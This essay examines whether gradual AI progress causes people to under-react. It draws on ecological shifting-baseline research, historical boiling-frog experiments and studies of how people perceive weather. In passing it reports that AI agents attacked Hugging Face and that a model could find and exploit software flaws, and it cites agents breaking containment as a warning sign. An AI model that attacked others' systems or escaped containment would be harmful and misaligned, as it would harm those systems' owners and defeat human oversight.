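# Shifting baselines and habituation to step-by-step AI progress

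## The claim that gradual AI progress comes to feel normal

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly coined the term "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995 for the tendency to treat recently known conditions as normal, so that a large change made of many small ones attracts little attention. The same may happen with AI. Models improve version by version, often only weeks or months apart, and people who use each version may soon take it for granted. If they do, society might also take dangerous abilities for granted, provided those abilities arrive slowly enough.

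AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad shows how fast an astonishing result can become ordinary. The Olympiad is a yearly contest of six hard problems for competitors under 20. In 2022 a forecasting tournament gathered 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would score at gold-medal level by July 2025, and the experts gave an 8.6% chance. An AI did reach that level by then.

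AI scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad rose over three summers. In 2024 a Google system earned a silver-medal score by solving four of the six problems over two to three days. A year later a Google model scored 35 points, enough for gold, but AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reported the result as a human win because five young competitors had full marks. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the investor Deedy Das gave the July 2026 problems to four models that month and announced that each had scored 42 out of 42.

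The perfect scores made the news, but by then a gold-level score alone, which the forecasters had doubted, had become a detail in a price comparison. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, looked for the cheapest way to reach a gold-level score. A small Chinese model scored 30 points, one above the cutoff, for 12 cents.

### What a model release is

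The AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, or LLMs. Each consists of a vast set of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers, first until the model predicts text well and then until it produces answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. After training and testing, the company releases the model, which means giving it a name and a version number and letting customers use it. Customers may use it in a chat window or through an "agent", a program that lets the model take actions on a computer, such as editing files and running code.

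OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set most of the pace, and they release models on no fixed schedule. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted five times in November 2025 when the title of best model changed hands among them, though he acknowledges that the title rests mostly on impressions. Anthropic alone released six models in about a year, or one every two months: Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 by late February, Fable 5 in June, then Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 by early November.

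Such counts depend on what counts as a release. OpenAI put out four variants of GPT-5.1 that November, which could fairly be considered four releases or one. One of the datasets in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* leaves out minor variants. Another corrects for the fact that more frequent releases can make progress look faster even if it isn't.

Willison (2026) writes in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that new models are usually "incremental improvements" on the last ones, but occasionally one crosses an "invisible line" and something that didn't really work starts working. His example is the coding agent, which in November 2025 went from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use.

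Small gains in an AI agent's accuracy on each step can greatly increase the share of whole jobs it finishes. In an invented example, an agent must get 50 steps right in a row to finish a job, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of such jobs (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). At 98% per step it will finish 36%, and at 99.5% it will finish 78%. Someone who looks only at the per-step score will see a gain of a few points, even though the tool has gone from useless to useful for people who hand over whole jobs.

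Small changes also add up in one person's use of AI. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, lists his own uses year by year, though as a co-founder of Anthropic he is not a typical user. In the summer of 2023 he had AI check his writing for typos. By May 2026 he could ask it for 20 graphs of AI progress, and it would read a few hundred papers and make the graphs in minutes, which he estimates would have taken him weeks. Few of the entries in between look dramatic. They include advice on feeding a baby, a text adventure game and some codenames for his fiction.

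Clark also missed a few steps while he was on paternity leave from November 2025 to late February. When he came back, he found that some colleagues had stopped writing code altogether and now managed a model that wrote it for them. He had tried that model at home and knew it was good, but he hadn't grasped how much it had changed the company.

### Baseline, standard, forecast, surprise and alarm

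Talk of "getting used to AI" runs several things together, and the argument about under-reaction needs them apart.

A *baseline* is the level a person treats as normal when judging whether something is unusual. In late 2026, for example, Willison gave Anthropic's models access to five microphones in a room full of boxes to find a mysterious beep, and they located it to within about 40 centimetres. He writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) that models of that class are now "the baseline for what I expect from a frontier model" (one of the most capable models available).

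A *standard* is the quality a person demands of an AI answer before accepting it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that chatbot users raised their standards over time, judging unchanged models more harshly. Someone can have a low baseline and a high standard. For example, a lawyer may consider invented citations normal for AI and still refuse to accept any.

A *forecast* is a person's prediction of what AI will be able to do and when. The 2.3% for olympiad gold is an example. Clark also made one in May 2026, predicting that by April 2027 a team of humans and an AI system would make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize.

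*Surprise* is the gap between a person's baseline and what they encounter. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time any computer needs to solve certain logic puzzles. AFP headlined its report on scientists' reactions *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

Other people may not be surprised by the same sort of leap. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. In *Mythos is Just the New Normal*, Miessler (2026) told readers to expect such a jump every few months. This lack of surprise doesn't require any forgetting, because Miessler's idea of normal already includes frequent jumps. He is therefore a poor example of someone whose baseline has shifted without their noticing.

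*Alarm* is concern about harm from AI strong enough to show in a person's answers, choices or demands for action. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expresses strong alarm in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He summarises his position on AI as three lines of the letter A, and writes that when he puts his children to bed, he feels in the pit of his stomach the question of what future they can have.

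A person's standards, surprise and alarm can move in different directions. A programmer in late 2026 might reject code that would have delighted her in 2022, shrug at the newest release, and begin to lose sleep over what agents might do unsupervised. Her standards and alarm have risen while her surprise has fallen. Her standards depend on what else she could get, her surprise on what she has recently seen, and her alarm on what she thinks the systems could do to people.

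Evidence about whether people have changed what they expect of AI cannot settle whether they have become less alarmed by it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2025) remarked that wonders become routine. He was describing expectations, so his remark does not by itself show that dangers become routine too.

### The argument for under-reaction

The worry about gradual progress can be written as an argument with five premises.

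1. AI capability reaches most people in small, frequent steps.
2. People judge each step against recent experience, so it seems ordinary.
3. Alarm follows how unusual a step seems, not the level that capability has reached.
4. Public and official action depends on alarm.
5. Nothing else makes up for missing alarm.

The conclusion is that society will under-react to dangerous capability that arrives gradually, meaning that people will respond less than they would have if the same capability had arrived all at once. This argument is the story of the frog in slowly heated water, divided into stages that can be checked separately. Clark gives a version of this conclusion when he warns that societies that stand by as AI multiplies will have to scramble, as they did after acting too late on the exponential spread of COVID.

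The argument works only if all five of its premises are true. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Independence is doubtful, since someone who rarely encounters AI will differ from a daily user at several stages at once, but the calculation shows that claims can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true.

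Even if a premise is false, society may still be reacting badly. Clark also describes competition between companies and countries that drowns out concern for humanity as a whole. That competition could lead to a weak response even if people were very frightened.

### What would count against each premise

People can only get used to small, frequent steps if they encounter them. If most people skip most versions, or learn about AI mainly from the occasional big news story, they see progress as a few large jumps, and the argument fails at its first step. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Lambert, an AI researcher, had just spent a few weeks away for his wedding in New England, where he found it would have been very easy not to think about AI at all. People who liked AI thought of it as a way to make fun images or as a better Google search.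 Yet many of them had heard that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and brought it up with him. Companies can make the jumps larger by holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April before it sold a restricted relative, Fable 5, in June.

The claim that people judge by recent experience would be doubtful if they readily compared today's AI with that of years ago and found the difference enormous. Aaronson does this when he says that the news of a few weeks in 2026, sent back twenty years, would have looked to him like the start of an AI takeoff. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a similar exercise, in which the writer's friend thought back to 1995 and decided that most people then would have called current AI humanlike. But a person has to choose to make this comparison,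 and Aaronson complains that others instead dismiss whatever AI has just done and promise to reconsider when it does the next thing. A better test would ask a broad sample of people what AI could do in 2022, check their answers against the record, and then ask how large the change has been.

Evidence against the link between alarm and unusualness would be alarm that holds steady or grows among people who find each new step ordinary. Aaronson seems alarmed by the level AI has reached, since he measures it against warning signs that sceptics named in 2006, such as agents breaking out of containment and machines solving the most famous problems in mathematics. But he was writing in the week after AI helped to solve one of those problems, so the news was also unusual. His later post is slightly stronger evidence. By November such feats were arriving days apart, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each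 just proved, on the same day, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Repetition had not calmed him. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) admits to doing so and asks whether anyone can blame him. However, he is one blogger with a professional stake in the subject, and only surveys that follow many people over time could show whether he is typical.

The premise that governments act only when people are alarmed would be false if they acted without much alarm. The handling of Fable 5 is a case to examine. Willison recalls that three days after the model's release in June, the US government put it under export controls that in effect banned it until 1 July. This would count against the premise if officials were following a routine rule, but would fit it if they were alarmed. Widespread alarm without action would not refute the premise, which is only that alarm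 is necessary for action.

Finally, protection might come from something other than public alarm. Engineers fix security holes because that is their job, and a company may hold back a product because of its own tests, before the public has had a chance to react. At a developers' conference in September 2026, Willison counted around 40 of 277 sessions that touched on the security of agents or on sandboxing, which means restricting what a program can reach. Clark describes teams at Anthropic building instruments to watch the company's many agents and work out which behaviour is normal. Such work would refute the premise only if it were good enough to replace what an alarmed public would have demanded. Willison had predicted in January that the industry would finally solve sandboxing in 2026, but in September he credited the industry with a lot of effort.

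## Shifting baseline syndrome in ecology and how to test for it

Pauly, a fisheries scientist, set out the idea in a one-page essay. He argued that fisheries scientists treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural state and measure later losses against them. When they retire, their successors do the same with the smaller stocks that remain. As a hypothetical example, a stock that falls by 40% during each of three successive careers loses 78% of its fish (1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78), but no scientist sees a fall of more than 40%.

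Others had noticed something similar. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, point to a forerunner from 1903, the Australian fisheries official H. C. Dannevig. He had asked fishers whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off, and found that opinion changed remarkably evenly from the younger fishers to the older ones. In *Design with Nature* (1969), the landscape architect Ian McHarg compared modern landscapes with those of ancient peoples. In 1995, the year of Pauly's essay, Kahn and Friedman reported that inner-city children tolerated more environmental damage than expected. This became known as generational amnesia, in which newcomers take the conditions they first met as normal because nobody told them about earlier ones.

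Communities can forget even a striking animal. *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Jones, 2021) describes a study in which researchers showed people in China photographs of the baiji, a Yangtze river dolphin that had almost disappeared. Younger people, especially those under 49, were less likely to recognise it.

Soga and Gaston, in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, name three causes of the syndrome: old data are scarce, people spend less time in nature, and fewer people can tell one species from another. Most European wildlife monitoring schemes began late in the 20th century, when human pressure had already reached more than half its current level. People who don't see how much has been lost tolerate further loss, lower their standard for a healthy environment and, if they are officials, set weaker targets. The environment then gets worse, and the next generation starts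 from a lower baseline.

This feedback loop resembles the argument for under-reaction to AI and has a similar weakness. A lower baseline could plausibly lead to weaker action, but it is harder to show that it does. For official targets, Soga and Gaston give the example of the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, where fish have been declining for centuries but the targets for a protected area rest on present-day data alone. The officials clearly used a recent baseline, but they may have known about the historical records and thought them too patchy to use.

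### The test of Papworth and colleagues

Older people often describe a richer past than younger people do, but that alone doesn't show that baselines have shifted. In 2005 Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published interviews with 108 fishers from three generations in the Gulf of California. The oldest named four or five times as many depleted species and fishing sites as the youngest. Jones objects that, without data on the fish for comparison, this difference mainly shows that the older fishers had experienced more. They might also have been wrong about the past.

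Sarah Papworth and three colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2009. It requires researchers to show from independent data that the environment changed, and then compare people's accounts of the past and present with those data. Researchers can then reach one of four conclusions.

Suppose sparrows were the most common birds in a village 20 years ago and pigeons are now. Under *generational amnesia*, everyone knows that pigeons are the most common today, but only older residents know that sparrows used to be. Under *personal amnesia*, even residents who lived among the sparrows believe pigeons were always the most common. Under *change blindness*, residents never noticed the change, much as people in laboratory experiments can miss a slow change in a picture. Under *memory illusion*, they recall a change that didn't happen, such as a decline in robins.

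Personal amnesia and change blindness are hard to tell apart, because in both cases people say that nothing has changed. One clue is whether they describe the village as it is now or as it used to be. If pigeons have replaced sparrows as the most common birds, someone with personal amnesia has forgotten that sparrows used to be more common and thinks it was always pigeons, while someone with change blindness hasn't noticed the change and thinks it is still sparrows.

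Researchers also disagree about which of these count as shifting baseline syndrome. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) includes all four, whereas Papworth's team reserved the term for the two kinds of amnesia. The narrower usage seems more helpful because it separates people who have forgotten the past and need reminding of it from people who never noticed the change and need to be told about the present.

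Papworth's team tried the test in three places. In two of them, the team studied people who hunted wild animals for meat, but had too little data on the animals to reach a conclusion. In the third, a Yorkshire village, they compared the answers of 50 residents with bird counts. Older residents were more accurate than younger ones about which birds had been most common in the past, but no more accurate about the present, as generational amnesia predicts. Eighteen of the 50 residents (36%) named the same three birds for both periods. These people tended to name birds that were common at the time of the survey, which suggests personal amnesia.

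Eighteen people in one village is a small sample. A 2015 study led by Fernández-Llamazares covered 300 adults in 13 Bolivian villages and also found that older people recognised more of the change. But the team lacked wildlife data for each village, so it couldn't closely compare people's answers with what had happened around them.

### Larger studies since 2020

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) had better data in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*. They surveyed 330 people in south-east England, where bird counts go back to 1966. Participants ranked up to ten species from most to least common, once for the present and once for the year they were 18. The researchers then correlated each ranking with the bird counts. A score of 1 meant the order matched perfectly, and −1 meant it was the exact reverse.

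Age made no difference to accuracy about the present. Accuracy about the past, measured as a correlation, rose by 0.007 with each year of age, or by about 0.28 over 40 years, even though older people had to think back further. Generational amnesia should produce this pattern, but younger people were just as good at saying which species had increased or declined since they were 18, which is arguably what matters most for noticing a loss. The answers of participants of all ages also tended to match the past better than the present. Perhaps young and old shared an outdated picture of British birds that happened to fit the years when the older ones were 18.

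There was very little evidence of personal amnesia. Of the 199 people who had lived in the region at both times and whose local birds had changed, 37 (19%) gave the same ranking for both times, but only four of those rankings (2% of the 199) matched the current counts. Because the match had to be perfect, the test could have missed some people with personal amnesia. Even so, the share who saw no change was about half that in Yorkshire.

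The same study was one of the few to test whether baselines are linked to concern. Participants rated each species' need for conservation attention from 0 to 5. Older people gave higher scores to two of the three species that had declined most, the house sparrow and the tree pipit. For the sparrow, the odds of a higher score rose by 3.6% with each year of age, which would roughly quadruple them over 40 years. Jones and colleagues conclude that shifting baselines weaken support for conservation. But age made no difference for the cuckoo, the third declining species, and a similar age effect appeared for blue tits and goldfinches, which had been increasing, so older people may just care more about birds.

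People who monitor wildlife as part of their work seem less susceptible. Jones and two colleagues interviewed 44 staff and volunteers who helped manage birds at English nature reserves, pairing people from the same reserve. They asked about three species that had declined nationally and three that had increased. If baselines had shifted, the more experienced member of each pair should have given higher peak numbers for the declining birds. Experience had no significant effect on estimates of current or maximum numbers, or on the targets people would set. A sample this small could miss a modest effect, but the researchers calculated that any effect would probably be too small to matter in practice.

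A study of 54 coral reef experts in Florida also found that neither age nor experience affected their baselines. This may be because only 17% of them said they relied on their own impressions over other data when making decisions. The study would not pass Papworth's test, though, because its evidence of change on the reefs came from the experts themselves.

The broadest evidence comes from *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024), which reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries. Of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction, 55 (86%) had older people holding the higher baseline. The pattern is consistent, but the review counted every result equally, whatever its size or statistical significance. Most of the studies lacked detailed data on past conditions, so they would fail Papworth's test too. All 73 compared people of different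 ages at a single time, so none tracked whether the same people's baselines moved over the years.

The case closest to AI may be Qunli New Town in the Chinese city of Harbin, because nature there recovered after a decline. The number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. Gao and colleagues compared the answers of 1,018 people with official data and found that most judged the changes correctly. How long people had known the area predicted their knowledge, but their age did not. For each year later that people arrived, they gave about 2.4% fewer correct answers about the time before the town was built, but also about 1.5% fewer about the present. Generational amnesia requires newcomers to know the present as well as anyone, so part of the gap in their knowledge of the past is ordinary unfamiliarity.

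### The test applied to AI

To run Papworth's test on AI, researchers would need an independent record of what the best public models could do at two dates, such as the end of 2022 and the end of 2026. Old models that still run would be ideal, because researchers could give them new tasks. They would then ask a broad sample of people which tasks on a list AI could do at each date, and compare the answers with the record. Based on the result from Harbin, a "generation" would be people who started using AI at about the same time, whatever their age.

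| Outcome | What the observer would have to find |
|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | People who started in 2022 and people who started in 2026 are equally accurate about today's models, but the newcomers credit the 2022 models with abilities that those models lacked. |
| Personal amnesia | People who used the 2022 models themselves believe that those models could already do what today's can. |
| Change blindness | People who have used one version after another still describe AI as it was in 2022, and say that little has changed. |
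| Memory illusion | People recall a change that did not happen, for example that a frozen model (one whose version has not changed) used to be better. |

Everyday observations rarely meet this standard. People can only overlook a change if they were exposed to it. Lambert met people in New England who thought of AI as a way to make fun images, but some of them may never have tried a newer model, so their view is not clear evidence of change blindness. Similarly, Jones and colleagues left two participants out of their analysis because the ranking of the participants' local birds had not changed since they were 18.

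Complaints that an unchanged model has got worse are also ambiguous, because users may misremember its earlier answers, or may remember them correctly and now demand more. People who began voting later on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two AI answers, could stand in for a new generation, but their votes don't record what they believe about the past.

To measure alarm as well as baselines, the observer would have to ask people how worried they are, and check whether those who remember 2022 accurately are more worried than equally heavy users who don't. The bird study came close, but it compared concern by age and perceived trend, so it didn't establish that people cared less about a species because they had the wrong idea of its past.

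### Where the analogy with fisheries may fail

People can get used to having more of something as well as less, so the analogy between fish stocks and AI can still hold even though fish stocks fall and AI capability rises. In north-central Arizona, pine forests grew denser over a century because people kept fire out of them. Soga and Gaston cite a survey in which residents who lived near the forests were less likely to support thinning them. The researchers who ran the survey suspected that these residents had grown used to dense forest and had trouble seeing a thinned one as healthy.

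AI differs in that the same rise in capability can be both a benefit and a danger. Mark Henry, in a 2021 book about progress in Ireland, extended the idea of shifting baselines to slow improvements and called people's failure to appreciate them "Progress Attention Deficit". A programmer who forgets how bad coding agents used to be fits this description, since she undervalues what she has gained. The argument for under-reaction depends instead on her overlooking how much more harm the same agents could now do, and she might well make one mistake without the other.

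Ecologists know little about how baselines respond to improvement. Soga and Gaston found that younger people held the higher baseline in only 9 of 77 measures, and most of those differences were not statistically significant. But almost all the studies came from places where the environment was getting worse, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether upward shifts are rare or whether researchers seldom look for them. The English reserve workers showed signs of an upward shift for just one of the six species.

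The speed of AI progress is a bigger problem for the analogy. Pauly's mechanism depends on the retirement of people who remember earlier conditions, but almost every adult who uses AI in 2026 can remember 2022. People who first tried a chatbot this year may be vague about earlier versions, but they remember life without one. Only children could grow up thinking that capable AI had always existed.

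For everyone else, the analogy relies mostly on personal amnesia, which has much weaker support than generational amnesia. The best evidence comes from the 18 villagers in Yorkshire and the four people in south-east England. Gao and colleagues also identify it in people who knew Harbin during the decline but reported only improvement. These people are a doubtful example, though, because they didn't believe things had always been the same.

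Faster change could make personal amnesia either more or less likely. Users have had only four years to forget the models of 2022, and a large change in four years should be easier to notice than the same change in 40. But someone who has used a dozen models in that time may struggle to recall what each one could do. The bird studies are little help because they mostly compare periods decades apart.

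Records of AI progress are also better than records of fish populations. Old test scores and recordings of early demonstrations survive, and researchers can rerun an old model if someone has kept a copy. Soga and Gaston regard the lack of historical data as the fundamental cause of shifting baseline syndrome, so people should be less prone to it with AI. The other causes they propose also fit AI poorly, since people are losing contact with nature but using AI more. The records still have gaps, because companies withdraw old models and a test on which every new model scores close to 100% can't measure further progress.

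Finally, conservationists often use the past as a target, so officials who forget how many fish there used to be may aim for too few. AI policy doesn't aim to restore the AI of 2022, and an official who has forgotten every earlier model can still test whether a new one can break into a bank's computers and decide that this is unacceptable. Alleway and colleagues also warn that ecological baselines can be nostalgic for a "pristine" nature that never existed. A limit based on the harm a model could do avoids this problem, provided that officials don't relax it as they get used to more capable models.

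When the past matters, a formal procedure can make up for poor memories. In eastern Australia, researchers reconstructed snapper catches from up to 60 years before the baseline then in use. According to Alleway and colleagues, this led fisheries managers to start their stock model from an earlier date. Similarly, a safety institute could compare each new AI model with one from several years earlier as well as with its immediate predecessor.

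## The boiling frog and what people do when warming is slow

In the best-known story about gradual change, a frog that lands in boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that slowly warms stays until it dies. People have told it to warn against détente in the Cold War, global warming and abusive partners. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) apply the image to AI in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, but their claim is that relying on AI wears down people's own persistence. That could be true even if nobody got used to AI progress.

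### What the frogs did

In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the location of the soul, slowly heated two frogs, one intact and one whose brain he had removed. Grist's *Turns out humans are not like slowly boiling frogs* quotes an 1873 account in which the intact frog grew uneasy at 25 °C, struggled harder and harder to get out, and died at 42 °C. The frog without a brain sat still throughout.

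Three years after Goltz, Heinzmann heated frogs from about 21 °C to 37.5 °C over 90 minutes and reported that even intact ones didn't try to escape. In one trial, an unrestrained frog resting on moss under the water showed no reaction up to 39 °C. The experiment failed whenever the water warmed by more than about 0.3 °C a minute.

Carl Fratscher heated his frogs even more slowly in 1875. Two of them stayed put for more than two hours while the water rose from about 20 °C to 38 °C for one and 36.5 °C for the other, and eventually stopped breathing. He started at the same pace with a third frog, but when he turned up the flame, the frog became very agitated and tried to get out. The biologist William Thompson Sedgwick concluded in 1888 that Goltz and Heinzmann had disagreed only because they had heated their frogs at different speeds.

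Modern zoologists mostly reject the story. The Harvard biologist Douglas Melton said in 1995 that a frog would die in boiling water rather than jump out, and would leave cold water before it got hot. In 2002 Victor Hutchison, who had studied how amphibians cope with heat, called the legend entirely incorrect. But he was describing experiments in which the water warmed five or six times as fast as in Heinzmann's, so they don't contradict Heinzmann's result.

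Three researchers in São Paulo ran a better test in 2018, although they used a dry container instead of water. All 15 normally hydrated bullfrogs climbed out, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, however fast the researchers heated them. Of another 15 that were severely dehydrated, eight stayed in the container and died.

| Experiment | Warming per minute | What intact frogs did |
|---|---|---|
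| Goltz, 1869 | 3.8 °C | Tried to escape from 25 °C |
| Experiments described by Hutchison, 2002 | About 1 °C | Became more active, then jumped out |
| São Paulo, 2018 (no water) | 0.17 to 0.87 °C | All 15 hydrated frogs left at about 36 °C |
| Heinzmann, 1872 | Just under 0.2 °C | Did not try to escape |
| Fratscher, 1875 | 0.12 to 0.13 °C | Stayed until they stopped breathing |

The slowest heating in São Paulo was about as slow as Heinzmann's, which counts against the boiling frog story, but no modern experiment heated frogs as slowly as Fratscher did. The old results may well be real, but they don't show that the frogs failed to notice the heat. Heinzmann thought that frogs fell into a sleep-like state beyond a certain temperature. His could no longer move at around 37.5 °C, less than two degrees above the temperature at which the bullfrogs left. A frog that waits slightly too long may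 therefore want to leave but be unable to move.

The bullfrogs also responded to how hot they were, however quickly they had warmed. If people responded to AI the same way, their alarm would depend on its level of capability rather than on how unusual each step seemed, and the third premise of the argument for under-reaction would be false. Frogs are poor evidence about people, so this only illustrates what the premise rules out.

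### Noticing, minding and acting

Someone who calls the public a boiling frog could mean that people don't notice a change, that they notice it but don't mind, or that they mind but do nothing. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent handle a few more of its payments each month. After two years, a manager may not realise how many payments the agent now makes. She may know the number and be comfortable with it, or she may worry about it but go along because rival banks are doing the same. An outsider would see the same inaction in each case, but a monthly report on the agent's payments would help only the manager who hadn't noticed.

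In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, the American scientist Jared Diamond (2003) divides failures in a similar way. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it when it arrives, fail to try to solve it, or try and fail. He counts "creeping normalcy", which he called "creeping normality" in his 2005 book *Collapse*, as a failure to perceive.

In Diamond's account, creeping normality requires change to be noisy as well as slow. Summer temperatures may go up or down by several degrees from one year to the next, so a rise of a fraction of a degree a year takes a long time to spot. Each year is only slightly worse than the last, and people's idea of normal shifts with it. Diamond had already used this idea in 1995 to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last tree, since the forest had disappeared gradually over decades.

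Diamond attributes failure to act to people's incentives, which can prevent action even when nobody has got used to the problem. Until 1971, mining companies in Montana typically dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers and ponds, because no state law required them to clean up. Once there was a law, companies found that they could extract the ore and declare bankruptcy before paying for the clean-up. Diamond points out that a few winners in such cases gain a lot and are highly motivated, while each of the many losers would gain too little from stopping them to make much effort. The competition between AI companies that Clark describes could work in much the same way.

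Diamond's scheme has no separate category for people who see a problem clearly but have stopped minding it. The argument that people under-react to AI depends heavily on there being such people, because its third premise is that alarm fades as new abilities start to seem ordinary. Research on the weather has come closer to testing that premise than the bird surveys did.

### Tweets about unusual weather

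Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how quickly people stop remarking on unusual temperatures. They used 2.18 billion geolocated tweets from 12.8 million people in the continental United States, posted between March 2014 and November 2016. They identified tweets about weather using a list of weather words, and checked 6,000 tweets by hand to see how well this worked.

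For each county and each week of the year, the researchers took the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a reference and measured how far the same week departed from it in each later year. Some counties had warmed a lot in certain seasons, while others had hardly changed or had cooled, so the researchers could compare places that had the same unusual weather but different recent histories. They adjusted for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

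Moore and colleagues found that people tweet more about the weather when it is unusually cold, but that this effect disappears after about five years in a row of similar cold. For example, a January week 3 °C colder than in the 1980s would draw extra tweets in a county where such cold was new, but not in one where every January had been like that for six years. In hot, humid places, unusual heat became unremarkable even faster, though that estimate was less precise. People in counties that had recently warmed also commented more on cold weather, as expected if their baseline had moved up.

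The researchers found that people seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with the years two to four years back counting most. Pauly's shifting baseline syndrome takes a career or a generation, but this shift happened within a few years, among people who had lived through the earlier weather or could have.

People may have stopped remarking on the cold because they had adapted, for example by buying warmer coats, and it no longer bothered them. Or they may simply have come to expect it. To find out which, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that contained no weather words, using two standard tools that score how positive or negative a text is.

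Moore and colleagues found that a week of unusual cold made people's tweets more negative in cold weather, as did a week of unusual heat in hot, humid weather. If people had adapted, this effect should have shrunk with repeated exposure, but the researchers found no sign that it did. After five to ten years of the same unusual temperatures, long after people had stopped talking about them, their tweets were still more negative. The researchers concluded that expectations had changed with little or no adaptation.

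People's surprise faded but their discomfort didn't, whereas the frog story assumes that both fade together. This is the most important result for the argument about AI. If the same is true of AI, people who are no longer surprised by each new model may still dislike how the models affect them.

However, people can be in a bad mood without being alarmed. Someone who sleeps badly in a heatwave may be irritable on Twitter without worrying about the climate, or even realising that the heat is to blame. Heat also acts directly on the body, whereas a model's ability to help someone attack a power station doesn't affect most people until someone uses it. The tweets give some reason to think that a translator who has lost work to AI will go on minding after it has happened to many others, but much less reason to think that fear of a future disaster would last.

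People may stop tweeting about hot weather because the remark has become boring, even if they know it was cooler in the 1980s. The study compared counties and didn't follow individuals, so some of the people tweeting in 2016 may have moved in recently. People who share their location on Twitter may also differ from everyone else. Moore and colleagues estimate that media organisations posted less than 5% of the tweets, but news coverage could still have influenced what other people mentioned. They studied only average temperatures, and acknowledge that people may find it harder to get used to floods, storms and wildfires.

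None of this measures whether people act. Moore and colleagues did compare counties' belief in climate change with their recent temperatures, in what they call an initial analysis. Belief was related to how unusual those temperatures were against the moving baseline, even after allowing for how much each county had warmed since the 1980s. This supports the premise that people respond to what seems unusual rather than to the level reached. But people can believe in climate change without demanding that their government act on it.

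Finally, they applied their moving baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate up to 2100, assuming high greenhouse gas emissions. The warming becomes very large relative to the 1981 to 2010 average, but a typical year is only slightly warmer than people expect under the moving baseline, and on average 26% of years are cooler than expected. The country could keep getting hotter all century without ever seeming especially hot to its residents. This assumes that people will keep adjusting at the rate they did in the 2010s, even to temperatures well outside the range of the data. The researchers accept that extreme heat might provoke a different response.

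The window of two to eight years can't apply directly to AI. Someone applying it in late 2026 would judge today's models against those of 2018 to 2024 and find almost everything about them astonishing. But a given week of the year comes only once a year, so people experience unusual weather in that week at most five times in five years. A daily user of AI could experience a new model five times in a week. If the number of experiences matters more than the number of years, baselines for AI could move much faster than baselines for weather.

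### The lake that stopped freezing

Princeton, New Jersey, has largely escaped the floods, droughts and fires that make climate change obvious elsewhere. But Grace Liu, then a Princeton undergraduate, found that Lake Carnegie had not frozen over for several years and that residents missed skating on it. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers recall that this made them wonder whether people who ignore a slow rise on a temperature graph would pay attention to yes-or-no records, such as whether a lake froze each winter.

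Liu and three colleagues tested the idea in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). Participants read about an invented town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. One group then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a graph of whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers generated both datasets to have equally strong trends.

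According to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, people who saw the lake record rated climate change's impact on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had risen more, although their graph didn't show temperatures. In a second experiment, with 235 people and records from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

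The paper reports 799 participants for its main result, while SciCommBites gives 766 for the first experiment, perhaps after exclusions. The effect was moderate for a change of graph, at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If ratings follow a bell curve, about 66% of the lake group gave a higher rating than the temperature group's average, compared with 50% if the graphs had worked equally well.

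To find the reason, the researchers ran follow-up experiments with 398 people, asking whether they saw a point where the pattern clearly changed and in which year the shift was greatest. SciCommBites reports that 73% of those shown the lake graph saw such a point, compared with 56% of those shown the temperature graph, and that the lake group agreed more closely on when it happened. The researchers call the sudden shift an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual.

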